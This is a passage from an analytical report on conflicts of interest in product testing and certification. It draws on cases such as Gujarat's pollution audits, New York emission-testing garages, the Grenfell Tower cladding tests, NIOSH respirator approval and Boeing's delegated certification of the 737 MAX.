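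Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and only introduced changes in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so regulators cannot steer a friendly one to a favoured plant. But as of 2019, according to 3ie, the regulator was still reviewing the auditors' reports itself instead of having someone repeat measurements at the plants. This omits a main part of the reform and could make it work less well than it did in the experiment, because an auditor whom nobody back-checks can still take a bribe or skip the measurements. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the model and left their own rules unchanged.

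Cost does not seem a good reason to leave out the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the whole reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive.

### From factory chimneys to toy laboratories

An environmental audit resembles a laboratory test in the ways that matter most for the inequality. In both, a private tester approved by an authority measures something against a numerical limit, and the company that hopes to pass chooses and pays the tester. But their differences could make a product laboratory more or less reliable than a Gujarati auditor.

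Toy laboratories must pass accreditation assessments and usually take part in proficiency tests, so invented results are probably rarer than in Gujarat. The clearest warning sign there was charging less than the test cost to run, and there is no evidence that toy laboratories do this. Back-checks are also easier to interpret for toys than for chimneys, because the lead content of a toy stays the same while factory emissions change from day to day. A toy laboratory can keep part of the sample for someone else to measure.

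The Gujarati auditors took their own samples at the plant, whereas toy laboratories test what the manufacturer sends. Retesting the same sample would catch a dishonest laboratory, but not a manufacturer that had sent a specially made "golden sample". To catch both, the back-checker would also have to buy toys in shops.

Random assignment is harder when only a few laboratories have the right equipment, or when learning about a product takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in cases where auditors need time to learn about a client, as financial auditors do with a client's books. Proposals to assign AI auditors through a clearinghouse would face the same difficulty.

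### Competition among New York garages

Car owners in New York State choose which garage tests their car's emissions, and the garage usually wants to keep them as repair customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million of these tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could attract customers by being more likely to pass their cars, but not by charging less.

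Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year. Losing these customers could be expensive. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such bills as gross margin.

A garage can also profit from failing a car, because the owner may pay it for repairs. Bennett and colleagues think this incentive is weaker than the incentive to pass cars, because the owner can go to another garage, and after spending $450 on repairs can get a one-year exemption even if the car still fails.

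To estimate the effect of competition, the researchers counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station. They compared pass rates after allowing for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this amounts to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

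Because nobody retested the cars, a higher pass rate alone could not prove cheating, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that cheating would produce and honest testing would not. The test reads the car's diagnostic computer. A mechanic can erase the computer's fault codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has checked the car since. Cars from model year 2000 or earlier could pass with two indicators still reset, and newer cars with only one, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Each competitor raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. New stations, which badly needed customers, responded to competition about three times as strongly as the average station. The effect was close to zero for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

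The results for fleet stations are harder to interpret. City governments, universities and utilities ran these 442 stations and tested only their own vehicles there. The stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rate fell by about 0.8 percentage points with each extra neighbouring station. Competition cannot explain that fall, so areas with more stations may differ in unmeasured ways. Fleet stations with no neighbours also had a pass rate about 4 percentage points lower than comparable public stations. That is striking for organisations testing their own vehicles, although fleet vehicles may get heavier use.

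Private firms did all the public testing in New York, so fleet stations are the closest thing to a non-commercial tester in this study. The study therefore cannot show how much results would improve if stations were state-run or barred from doing repairs. In 1992 the US EPA assumed that programmes in which garages both tested and repaired cars were half as effective as test-only programmes, but in 1995 Congress stopped it from applying that assumption automatically.

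Direct estimates of false passes are much larger than the effect of one extra competitor. Bennett and colleagues cite three earlier studies, from California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Those figures mostly concern older tailpipe tests, which were easier to cheat. In a covert check in Salt Lake City in 2001, nearly 10 percent of stations openly tested one car in place of another.

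### PIP breast implants and the announced inspection

The tester in the next case may not have intended to help its client. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel in its approved design.

PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, as its notified body, the organisation designated under EU law to assess its products. TÜV Rheinland reviewed the implant's design documents and PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the design. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, it visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. The advance notice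 gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of ruptured implants.

The European Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts disagreed for years about TÜV Rheinland's responsibility in the case of the breast implant maker PIP, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found it negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

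PIP committed the fraud, but the inspection rules made it easy to conceal. A government inspector who phoned ahead and looked only at paperwork would probably have missed it too. The conflict of interest may have contributed, since a notified body that makes surprise visits risks losing clients to a less strict one. No notified body loses business this way if all of them have to make such visits, as the EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires. They must inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of devices when they do.

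### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and most of the insulation behind them was combustible too. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found failures at every stage of testing and certification.

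Arconic, which made the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower, had test results showing that they burned much more dangerously when folded into box shapes called cassettes than when riveted flat. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this. Kingspan relied for years on a 2005 fire test of its insulation, although it had since changed the product. Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, then left the boards out of its description of the wall.

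The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until its privatisation in 1997, ran that last test. The inquiry found BRE complicit in Celotex's deception and criticised its staff for advising manufacturers on how to meet the test criteria. In some cases, the inquiry saw signs that BRE had put keeping existing customers happy ahead of rigour and public safety.

Privatisation does not fully explain these failures. The inquiry traced poor practice in BRE's work on external walls back to 1991, six years before the sale. State ownership also does not help much if the government ignores test results. In 2001, the government paid BRE to test panels with the same kind of polyethylene core, and they burned violently. The government kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules.

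UKAS, the national accreditation body, was supposed to notice when laboratories and certifiers did poor work. The inquiry found that its assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations it was assessing. Accreditation generally has this weakness, because an assessor on a scheduled visit does not see what a laboratory does when a valued client asks for help.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test and certify products. In February 2025 the British government agreed to create the regulator but refused to give it those two jobs, arguing that they would create a new conflict of interest. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that has certified a panel may be slow to admit that the panel is dangerous. But the government's decision leaves the old conflict in place unless something else changes how manufacturers choose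 and pay laboratories. The government also consulted in 2025 on stricter rules for construction products and for the bodies that assess them. In January 2026 it moved the existing building safety regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, into a separate body, as a step towards the single regulator.

### Does reputation keep laboratories honest?

Defenders of private testing reasonably reply that a laboratory sells credibility, and that manufacturers have no reason to pay for its reports if buyers and regulators stop believing them. This protection should grow with the laboratory's size. A laboratory with 10,000 clients risks losing all of them when it lies for one, so its potential loss (L) is much larger than a small laboratory's, while its gain from the lie (V) is the same.

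The back-checks in Gujarat allow a partial test because they measured how accurate individual auditors were. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 auditors whom plants had hired in the ordinary way. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, seven of them by a statistically significant amount. The worst auditor's readings were too low by about one and a half standard deviations. But a few auditors were about right, and they had stayed in business even though most clients wanted low readings.

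More accurate auditors seemed to earn more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy received about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, a difference of 12 percent of the average price. There were so few auditors that this difference could easily be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate of the two also had 22 percent fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they were clean, while dirty plants bought cheap, flattering reports.

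Reputation encouraged accurate reporting, but mainly among plants with no violations to hide. Plants with violations, whose reports a regulator most needs to be accurate, valued a lenient auditor more. Across the market, 29 percent of reports were still false.

Credit rating agencies are a useful comparison because they are large, famous and few, which should make their reputations valuable. In two studies, an established name did not remove the effect of fees on their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other, and the gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

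Large size also offers limited protection because the whole company bears the loss if a scandal breaks, but a branch manager may decide how to treat an important client. If the manager's bonus depends on this year's sales, the manager may gain from favouring the client even when the company stands to lose more than it gains.

Legal liability and the threat of losing a licence also work through p and L, and p is often low. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of its testing stations in 2010. The audits and customer complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, which is less than 2 percent of stations. Damages can also come late. The Paris ruling against TÜV Rheinland came 11 years after regulators discovered the fraud, and a manager deciding today whether to annoy a client may have retired before a court awards damages.

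Repeat business is the weakest part of the reply. The manufacturer is the customer, so repeat business rewards accuracy only if the manufacturer wants accuracy. Many manufacturers do. For example, a toy maker who finds lead in a toy before shipping it can avoid a recall, so a good laboratory is worth paying for. But a manufacturer who mainly wants the certificate will return to whichever laboratory made it easiest to get.

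Reputation would give laboratories a stronger incentive to be accurate if outsiders could see which ones were. The head of Gujarat's regulator said that it already knew which auditors were good and which were bad. Publishing each laboratory's back-check results would let buyers know too, and would let accurate laboratories charge for their accuracy. OSHA does not rank the laboratories it recognises, so a manufacturer gains no extra credit with OSHA by choosing a stricter one.

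## Government test centres

When a government runs the tests itself, manufacturers can't choose their tester. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) does this for respirators, which protect workers from dust, smoke and gas. It tests new models at its laboratory near Pittsburgh before approving them. The EPA leaves most vehicle testing to the car makers and repeats some of their tests at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

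### How NIOSH approves a mask

American employers who require respirators must supply models that NIOSH has approved. OSHA enforces this in most workplaces, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) does so in mines. CDC's *Respirator Certification Fees* (2015), the rule that sets NIOSH's charges, calls the approval a licence because manufacturers could not make these sales without it.

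An N95 is a disposable mask whose filter stops at least 95 percent of fine test particles. NIOSH (2021) requires a company that wants to sell one to test it first, in the company's own laboratory or a private one, using NIOSH's published procedures. A company that prefers another method must show in a statistical study that the two methods agree. The company then sends NIOSH its results, drawings and quality plan, along with a $200 fee and at least 26 masks. The masks must come from a production run, because NIOSH does not approve prototypes.

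NIOSH reviews the design and the quality plan, then tests the masks itself. If the company is new, NIOSH also visits the factory before the final review. The company's own test results only qualify the mask for NIOSH's review and testing, whereas a private laboratory's report on a toy is usually the last test before sale.

The quality plan sets out how many masks the factory will inspect from each batch, and the rules are stricter for more dangerous defects. For a defect that would leave the wearer unprotected, or would reduce protection without the wearer noticing, the company must use a sampling plan based on a limit of 1 percent defective. For minor defects, the limit is 4 percent. If a defect could kill the user almost immediately, as some could in the breathing apparatus that firefighters carry into smoke, the company must inspect every unit and reject the whole batch if it finds the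 defect in any of them.

### Checks after approval

Every year, NIOSH examines respirators, or documents about them, from every company that holds an approval. It checks labels and instructions and can repeat the original approval tests on new respirators. It also audits about 100 sites a year, visiting each company's facilities about every two years to inspect records and interview employees. If a respirator fails, NIOSH can have the company stop selling it, recall it or change the design, and can revoke the approval.

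Buying masks from distributors protects against golden samples, which are units specially made or chosen to pass a test. But NIOSH charges the manufacturer for the masks it buys and waives the charge if the manufacturer supplies them, which a dishonest company would gladly do. CDC also admitted in 2015 that limited funding had restricted how many respirators NIOSH could test in these audits, and it raised the fees partly to expand the audits.

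### The EPA laboratory in Ann Arbor

Car makers test their own cars and send the results to the EPA. They certify cars in test groups, which are sets of models with similar engines and emission controls. The EPA then repeats some of the tests, which it calls confirmatory testing. TransportPolicy.net's undated *US: Compliance and Enforcement* reports that the agency had recently been selecting about 15 percent of test groups, two-thirds of them at random and the rest through targeting.

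The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing* lets the EPA demand any of the manufacturer's test vehicles and choose where to test them. The EPA can also test at the manufacturer's own facility, using instruments it specifies. A repeat test is useful only if the two laboratories would get similar results from the same car, so the EPA runs programmes with industry laboratories to compare their measurements, according to its *Technical Capabilities of the National Vehicle and Fuel Emissions Laboratory (NVFEL)*.

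Because the EPA selects some test groups at random, no manufacturer can be sure of escaping a check. If the EPA randomly selects 10 percent of groups, a manufacturer that falsifies the results for one group has a 10 percent chance of having that group retested. If it falsifies the results for ten groups, the chance that the EPA selects at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. The risk is higher if the EPA has grounds for suspicion, because it also runs targeted tests. A manufacturer also has more to lose than a private laboratory that lies for one client, because it may be unable to sell the car.

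These percentages are the chances of being selected, which can be much higher than the chances of being caught. The EPA repeats the test on a vehicle that the manufacturer prepared, so it can expose a false report but not a specially prepared car, or one that recognises the test, as Volkswagen's did. To find such cars, the EPA also has to vary the test and to test cars that ordinary owners have been driving.

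Rules on retests also matter. Under one of the EPA's confirmatory testing rules, reproduced by J. J. Keller, a manufacturer may request a retest, which the EPA then uses to determine compliance. Suppose a vehicle that exceeds the limit has a 10 percent chance of passing any single test through measurement error. With a retest available, its chance of passing rises to 19 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). This is the same effect as laboratory shopping, although the EPA sees both results.

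The design of MSHA's approval centre in West Virginia falls between these two. It tests equipment such as lamps and motors, which must not ignite methane in a coal mine. Since 2003, manufacturers have also been able to submit test results from an independent laboratory, but MSHA still decides whether to approve the equipment.

### The case for state testing

The main argument for a state laboratory is that it does not need to please the manufacturer. NIOSH does charge manufacturers, however, so the argument as it is often put, that a state laboratory has "no revenue from clients", is not quite true of it. NIOSH's *Respirator Certification Fees and STPs Overview* lists a fee for each test, $100 for each approval, and then about $120 a year to keep an active approval on file, plus audit fees. NIOSH therefore collects slightly more money when it approves a respirator than when it rejects one.

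This incentive is tiny, because the manufacturer cannot take this application or its next one elsewhere. The sums are also small. NIOSH's *About Respirator Approval Program* reports more than 9,000 active approvals, so the $120 charges bring in about $1.1 million a year. By comparison, both houses of Congress recommended $23 million for NIOSH's work on protective equipment in fiscal year 2026, according to *NIOSH Staffing Cuts Reversed*, an article by ISEA, the trade association of safety equipment manufacturers.

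NIOSH also refuses to offer faster service for a higher fee. When it proposed the current fees, one commenter pointed out that other certifiers offer this. NIOSH replied that it would treat applicants equally, whatever they were able or willing to pay.

A second advantage is legal power. A private laboratory usually runs the tests its client orders on the samples its client sends. Under eCFR's *Authorization for additional examinations, inspections, tests, and fees*, NIOSH can run any extra test it considers necessary to judge a respirator, and the applicant has to pay. For example, if a mask has an unusual valve that the standard tests do not cover, NIOSH can design a new test for it. The EPA's laboratory has a similar power because the agency can demand vehicles.

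State laboratories can also work with materials and information that governments keep from almost everyone else. When the government issued the fee rule in 2015, a US Army centre was testing respirators for soldiers and emergency workers against chemical warfare agents, under NIOSH's oversight. Few private companies could obtain these agents, and a government would hesitate to tell them which weapons it expected an enemy to use. Supporters of government AI institutes make a similar argument about classified intelligence.

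Finally, a state laboratory can do useful tests that manufacturers would have little reason to pay for. NIOSH collects emergency breathing devices from coal mines and tests whether months of knocks and vibration have damaged them. It does similar work on devices stored aboard Navy ships. When a firefighter dies and the breathing apparatus may have contributed, NIOSH can test that apparatus. It publishes the results and cannot keep them confidential, whereas a manufacturer would have little reason to publish a bad result.

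### Six weeks without approvals

Because a state laboratory does not depend on customers, it depends on politicians. On 1 April 2025, the US health department began laying off most of NIOSH's staff, about 90 percent according to Johnson (2025) in *NIOSH Approval of Respirators Alive and Well (After a Close Call)*. The respirator programme had about 100 applications in progress, according to a laid-off official quoted in CBS News' *Worker safety agency NIOSH lays off most remaining staff*.

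Karbal (2025), in *Federal cuts threaten to close Allegheny County lab that certifies N95s*, reports that this one laboratory had certified every N95. The layoff notices were therefore wrong about respirator approval when they described the employees' duties as unnecessary or virtually identical to work done elsewhere in the agency.

For about six weeks, the programme did no approval work. A screenshot from 11 May in CEPR's *NIOSH Cuts Leave Workers Gasping for Air* shows a notice on its website that it was not accepting new applications. The health department had stated that NIOSH's essential services would remain intact and uninterrupted. Manufacturers could not get refunds of their application fees, and no breathing apparatus had yet been certified to that year's new firefighting standards. Rich Metzler, a former director of the laboratory, said that checks on approved products stopped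 too. That may have been more serious than the delay to new approvals, because a defective mask already in use can injure someone.

Manufacturers, unions and professional bodies lobbied to reverse the cuts, and the department reinstated 328 NIOSH employees in May. The approval programme resumed on 15 May, according to ISEA. At first the staff could review applications but not test respirators, according to Johnson, some of whose sources for this are unnamed. By September they were handling all kinds of respirator again, but with less capacity than before. In January 2026 the administration revoked the remaining layoff notices, except for employees who had left voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Administration reinstates hundreds of health and safety officials who were laid off* (2026).

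NIOSH still granted 528 new approvals in 2025, according to its *eNews* (2026). The laboratory had made 1,776 approval decisions from 2021 to 2023, or about 590 a year, so the 2025 total was not drastically lower. NIOSH also reports shorter processing times, but its average excludes the shutdown because it starts in mid-May.

From January to June 2026, NIOSH (2026) approved 142 respirators, of which 87 were breathing apparatus. At that rate it would approve 284 in the year, about half the number for 2025. The laboratory may have less capacity, or manufacturers may have submitted fewer applications, but the approval count alone is not enough to tell which. NIOSH has also resumed its work against counterfeits and says it has acted to remove more than 1,000 misleading online listings since January 2025.

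The way the programme was rescued also creates a possible conflict of interest. ISEA calls itself NIOSH's "#1 Friend" and takes credit for restoring the approval programme. Its members are manufacturers who need approvals, so they have good reason to want a working laboratory. But a laboratory that relies on manufacturers to defend its budget may hesitate to anger them. There is no sign that this has changed a test result. The pressure is weaker than the one a private laboratory faces, because the whole industry lobbies for the budget, while failing a mask upsets only the company that made it.

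### One laboratory for the whole country

Problems much smaller than a mass layoff can also stop testing at a government laboratory. In February 2019, poor airflow in the fume hoods forced NIOSH to suspend its gas and vapour tests in Pittsburgh. Testing resumed on 26 March, and NIOSH (2019) expected to clear the queue by mid-May. In April 2024, interrupted payments to the volunteers who wear respirators during tests threatened further delays (NIOSH, *Temporary Delays in Applications that Require Human Test Participants*, 2024).

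A private laboratory can also have a broken fume hood, but its clients can go elsewhere. A toy maker can choose from hundreds of CPSC-accepted laboratories, so the closure of one would barely affect it.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that demand for respirators can also jump suddenly. *Frameworks for Protecting Workers and the Public from Inhalation Hazards* (2022), a report by a National Academies expert committee, examined how the country had coped. Lippy (2022) reports that the committee recommended adding third-party laboratories to the approval programme to speed up approvals and provide extra capacity in emergencies.

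NIOSH could do this without giving up its independence. Since 2015, its rules have allowed it to use an independent laboratory for certification tests. If NIOSH chose and paid that laboratory, the manufacturer would still have no influence over who tested its mask. Private laboratories could then keep testing if NIOSH's equipment failed. But they would not have solved the problem of April 2025, because NIOSH also had nobody to review the results and grant approvals.

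### Pay, politics and mixed duties

Government laboratories often struggle to match private salaries. The Minerals Management Service, which inspected oil rigs rather than testing products, had the same problem. It oversaw offshore drilling when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, and a presidential commission found in 2011 that its salaries were far too low to attract people with the expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. How much this matters depends on the product. Many chemists can measure lead in paint, but a government laboratory has more trouble hiring when only a few people understand the technology and companies want to hire all of them.

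The Minerals Management Service also had a conflict of interest. It collected billions of dollars for the government from the same offshore oil industry that it policed, and the commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had compromised safety. The government split the agency up after the disaster. The government itself gained when drilling went ahead, so the conflict existed without any company having to bribe or threaten anyone. A state-owned laboratory can face the same pressure if its ministry is also responsible for exports or jobs in the industry whose products the laboratory tests.

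NIOSH has no duty to promote respirator sales, so it largely avoids this problem. But politicians can have other reasons to want a particular result, or to want a result kept secret. The British government, for example, kept the alarming results of its 2001 cladding fire tests confidential. A duty to publish, like the one that applies to NIOSH's reports on firefighters' equipment, makes it harder to hide results.

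### Conditions for government laboratories that test toys

American law takes account of these risks when a government laboratory tests children's products. Most of the conditions CPSC applies concern the laboratory's relations with other parts of its own government. The law does not state their purposes, but the risks behind them are fairly easy to work out.

| Condition | Risk it answers |
|---|---|
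| As far as practicable, manufacturers can choose a laboratory that their own government does not control | The state forces exporters to use its laboratory, leaving no alternative if it is slow, expensive or biased |
| Nobody, including another part of government, has undue influence over the results | A trade ministry asks for a pass to protect exports |
| The laboratory gets no better treatment than other accepted laboratories in the country | The state uses privileges to drive private competitors out of business |
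| Other authorities give its results no extra weight | Customs officers wave through goods that the state laboratory tested and delay the rest |
| The laboratory has no undue influence over other authorities' decisions about its operations or the distribution of products | The laboratory gets officials to hold back products whose makers went to a competitor |

CPSC defines government control broadly, so that a state cannot avoid the conditions by setting up a nominally private company. A laboratory counts as government-controlled if the government owns even a small share of it, has an employee on its technical staff, funds it directly, appoints its chair, sets its staff's pay, can decide which work it accepts, or can close it. Fees for ordinary testing work do not count as government funding.

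Enforcement is the weak point. CPSC can read a laboratory's accounts and ownership records, but it can hardly check whether customs officers in another country treat two shipments of toys the same way.

NIOSH could not meet these conditions itself, because manufacturers have no other laboratory to choose and other American authorities accept only its approvals. That may be justified, since the toy conditions are meant to keep competition fair among laboratories that sell the same service, while NIOSH acts as a regulator and its monopoly stops manufacturers from shopping around. In exchange for that protection, the United States gives up the alternative laboratory that the first condition is meant to preserve.

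### Laboratories controlled by foreign governments

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates devices with radio transmitters, is stricter with some governments. In May 2025 it voted to exclude laboratories controlled by what it calls foreign adversaries. The published rule, FCC (2025), also covers certifiers and accreditation bodies. CPSC decides whether to accept a government laboratory based on its conduct, but under the FCC's rule a laboratory can lose its recognition because of who owns it, even if its measurements are accurate.

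The FCC's concern is national security. RCR Wireless' *FCC bans 'bad labs' from certifying devices* quotes its fear that such a laboratory would "do the bidding of a foreign adversary". The laboratory might, for instance, overlook a component that could be used for spying. The concerns the article describes are about ties to the Chinese Communist Party, state-owned companies and the Chinese military, not about false test results. That may be a reasonable basis for a security rule, since a laboratory could report thousands of accurate results before its government asked for a false one. Back-checks on ordinary products would give no warning of this.

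The FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories by April 2026 (FCC, 2026). Most laboratories in China were unaffected because the Chinese government did not own or control them. About 75 percent of electronic devices for the American market were still tested in China (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC to vote on proposal to ban Chinese labs*).

In the same month, the FCC proposed a much wider ban, covering all laboratories in countries that have no agreement with the United States to recognise each other's laboratories. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Broad Testing Lab Ban at April Open Meeting*, existing laboratories in those countries would lose their recognition over two years, while laboratories in the United States and partner countries would get faster reviews. The FCC also plans better checks on devices after sale and confidential channels for reporting suspected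 violations, which could catch a dishonest laboratory in any country.

Trade groups object that the ban would needlessly reduce the world's testing capacity, and two years is a short time to move most of an industry's testing. The 2025 rule targets laboratories controlled by a hostile government. The wider ban would also exclude laboratories based on their location and whether their host country recognises American laboratories in return, so it would remove privately owned laboratories in China, even those belonging to American or European companies.

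## Testing by the manufacturer itself

American regulators accept tests from manufacturers, who have the most obvious interest in a pass, even though the FCC excludes some laboratories because of who owns them. Car makers test their own cars for the EPA, and mask makers test their own masks before applying to NIOSH, but both agencies then run their own tests. Aircraft manufacturers and AI developers do much more of the checking themselves.

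### Why regulators allow it

Manufacturers usually know their products better than any outsider. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA would have to be many times larger to check every calculation itself. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* traces delegation back to the 1920s and argues that American aviation would probably have struggled without it.

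Manufacturers also own the test equipment, because they need it to develop the product, and they can start testing long before they have a finished product to send to a laboratory. In March 2016, on one of the first test flights of the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilot unknowingly triggered a fuel switch and shut down an engine. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that the aircraft landed safely and that Boeing eventually fixed the switch, although some senior officials were reluctant at first. Boeing found the fault through its own testing a year before the FAA approved the aircraft.

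The drawback is that the testers are not independent. American law deals with this mainly through firewalled laboratories for children's products and delegation for aircraft.

### Firewalled laboratories

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts a toy maker's own laboratory as "firewalled" only if it would protect consumers at least as well as an independent laboratory and has procedures for resisting the manufacturer's influence and immediately reporting any attempt at it. The CPSC says the laboratory must submit materials explaining these safeguards, including how it trains employees to report pressure, and the agency's career technical staff review the application. Immediate reporting matters because toys could reach shops while the laboratory and its parent company discussed the problem between themselves.

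Testing "at least as well as an independent laboratory" may be a less demanding standard than it sounds, because the manufacturer chooses and pays the independent laboratory too. A firewalled laboratory has the advantage that its parent company is less likely to take the work elsewhere over a failed test. Its employees face the pressure instead, because the manufacturer ultimately controls their pay and promotion.

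Manufacturers can also put pressure on independent laboratories. CPSC's *Undue influence* therefore requires every manufacturer covered by the rule to have a written policy against such pressure, train the appropriate staff and have them sign a statement that they attended.

Few companies have used the firewalled option. CPSC accepted four more such laboratories in 2010, bringing the total to 11, compared with nearly 250 accepted laboratories of all kinds. Two of the four belonged to Mattel, whose 2007 recalls of toys with lead paint had helped persuade Congress to require outside testing. However, a company that has just been through a large recall also has a strong reason to find lead before its customers do.

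The scheme's weakness is that most of its conditions concern procedures, which a laboratory can describe well on paper and ignore in practice. CPSC would get better evidence from back-checks. It could regularly buy toys that firewalled and independent laboratories have passed, and have another laboratory measure them to see whether the two kinds of laboratory protect children equally well.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

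Before an aircraft can go into service, its manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's safety rules, and the FAA must agree. Under a programme the FAA established in 2005, a manufacturer can form a unit of its own employees who make many of the compliance findings on the FAA's behalf. The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and to stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones.

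Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives, whom it appointed, paid and supervised. Under the older system, individual designated engineers had dealt regularly with a contact at the FAA. Under the new one, most representatives communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers and advisers, partly so that the specialists would receive fewer questions.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which could make it unstable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and automatically pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

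The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32 percent), and by November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent), according to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general given by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The 96 percent figure that people often give describes how much of its own work Boeing was certifying by 2018, and is not specific to the MAX. Bend Bulletin's *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* attributes it to an unnamed FAA official.

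The FAA first kept responsibility for safety documents about MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016 but did not repeat several tests. According to DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, Boeing also asked the FAA at least twice to leave MCAS out of pilots' manuals and training, saying that it would operate only far outside normal flight. On both fatal flights, it operated within the normal range. The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, three months after the first crash. An international team of regulators concluded that FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger if they had known the details.

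The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing was also small. It had 45 employees, of whom 24 were engineers, so there were about 62 Boeing representatives for every FAA engineer.

### What Boeing's representatives said about pressure

*Boeing pressured FAA-authorized engineers on safety issues* (Gates and Baker, 2019) describes a senior Boeing engineer who acted for the FAA on the MAX. In 2016 he resisted managers' demands for less stringent testing of the system that puts out engine fires.

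Others also felt pressure. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, 39 percent of the more than 520 respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. DeFazio and Larsen add that 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97 percent understood how to report pressure, but employees who know the procedure may still be too afraid to use it.

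Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered several airliners, so the figures do not describe the MAX team alone. Only about a third of the representatives responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so. But 39 percent of the 520 respondents, about 200 people, reported experiencing pressure. Even if nobody else had experienced it, that would be about 14 percent of the whole unit.

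### How much of the blame belongs to delegation?

Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing's Max Jet review to company* reports that Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told Congress in 2019 that delegation was "not self-certification". The FAA did keep the final decision, but that decision depended on what it knew. The House investigation found several cases in which representatives raised a safety issue inside Boeing and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to.

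Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing's engineers made bad assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and the company was in a hurry. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, for instance over the MAX's rudder cables, and giving all the work to FAA employees would not have prevented such decisions. The committee's Democratic staff, who blame the FAA heavily, wrote the House report, but its main figures on delegation and staffing come from the inspector general and the international team.

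The rules also seem to have been inadequate, since an unfinished FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing's handling of MCAS had complied with them.

### How much authority Boeing has in 2026

Fines were unlikely to change Boeing's behaviour. In August 2020, Reuters' *FAA employees survey* (2020) reported that the FAA had proposed fining the company $1.25 million for allegedly putting undue pressure on its representatives. The proposed fine equalled roughly half an hour of Boeing's 2018 gross profit, which was nearly $20 billion.

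Congress went further with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Act gives the FAA a say in who becomes a representative, prohibits managers from interfering with representatives' work, and requires manufacturers to disclose details of safety-critical systems like MCAS. In September 2022 the FAA told companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results, and gave representatives a way to speak freely with FAA officials at any time. These safeguards resemble those for firewalled laboratories.

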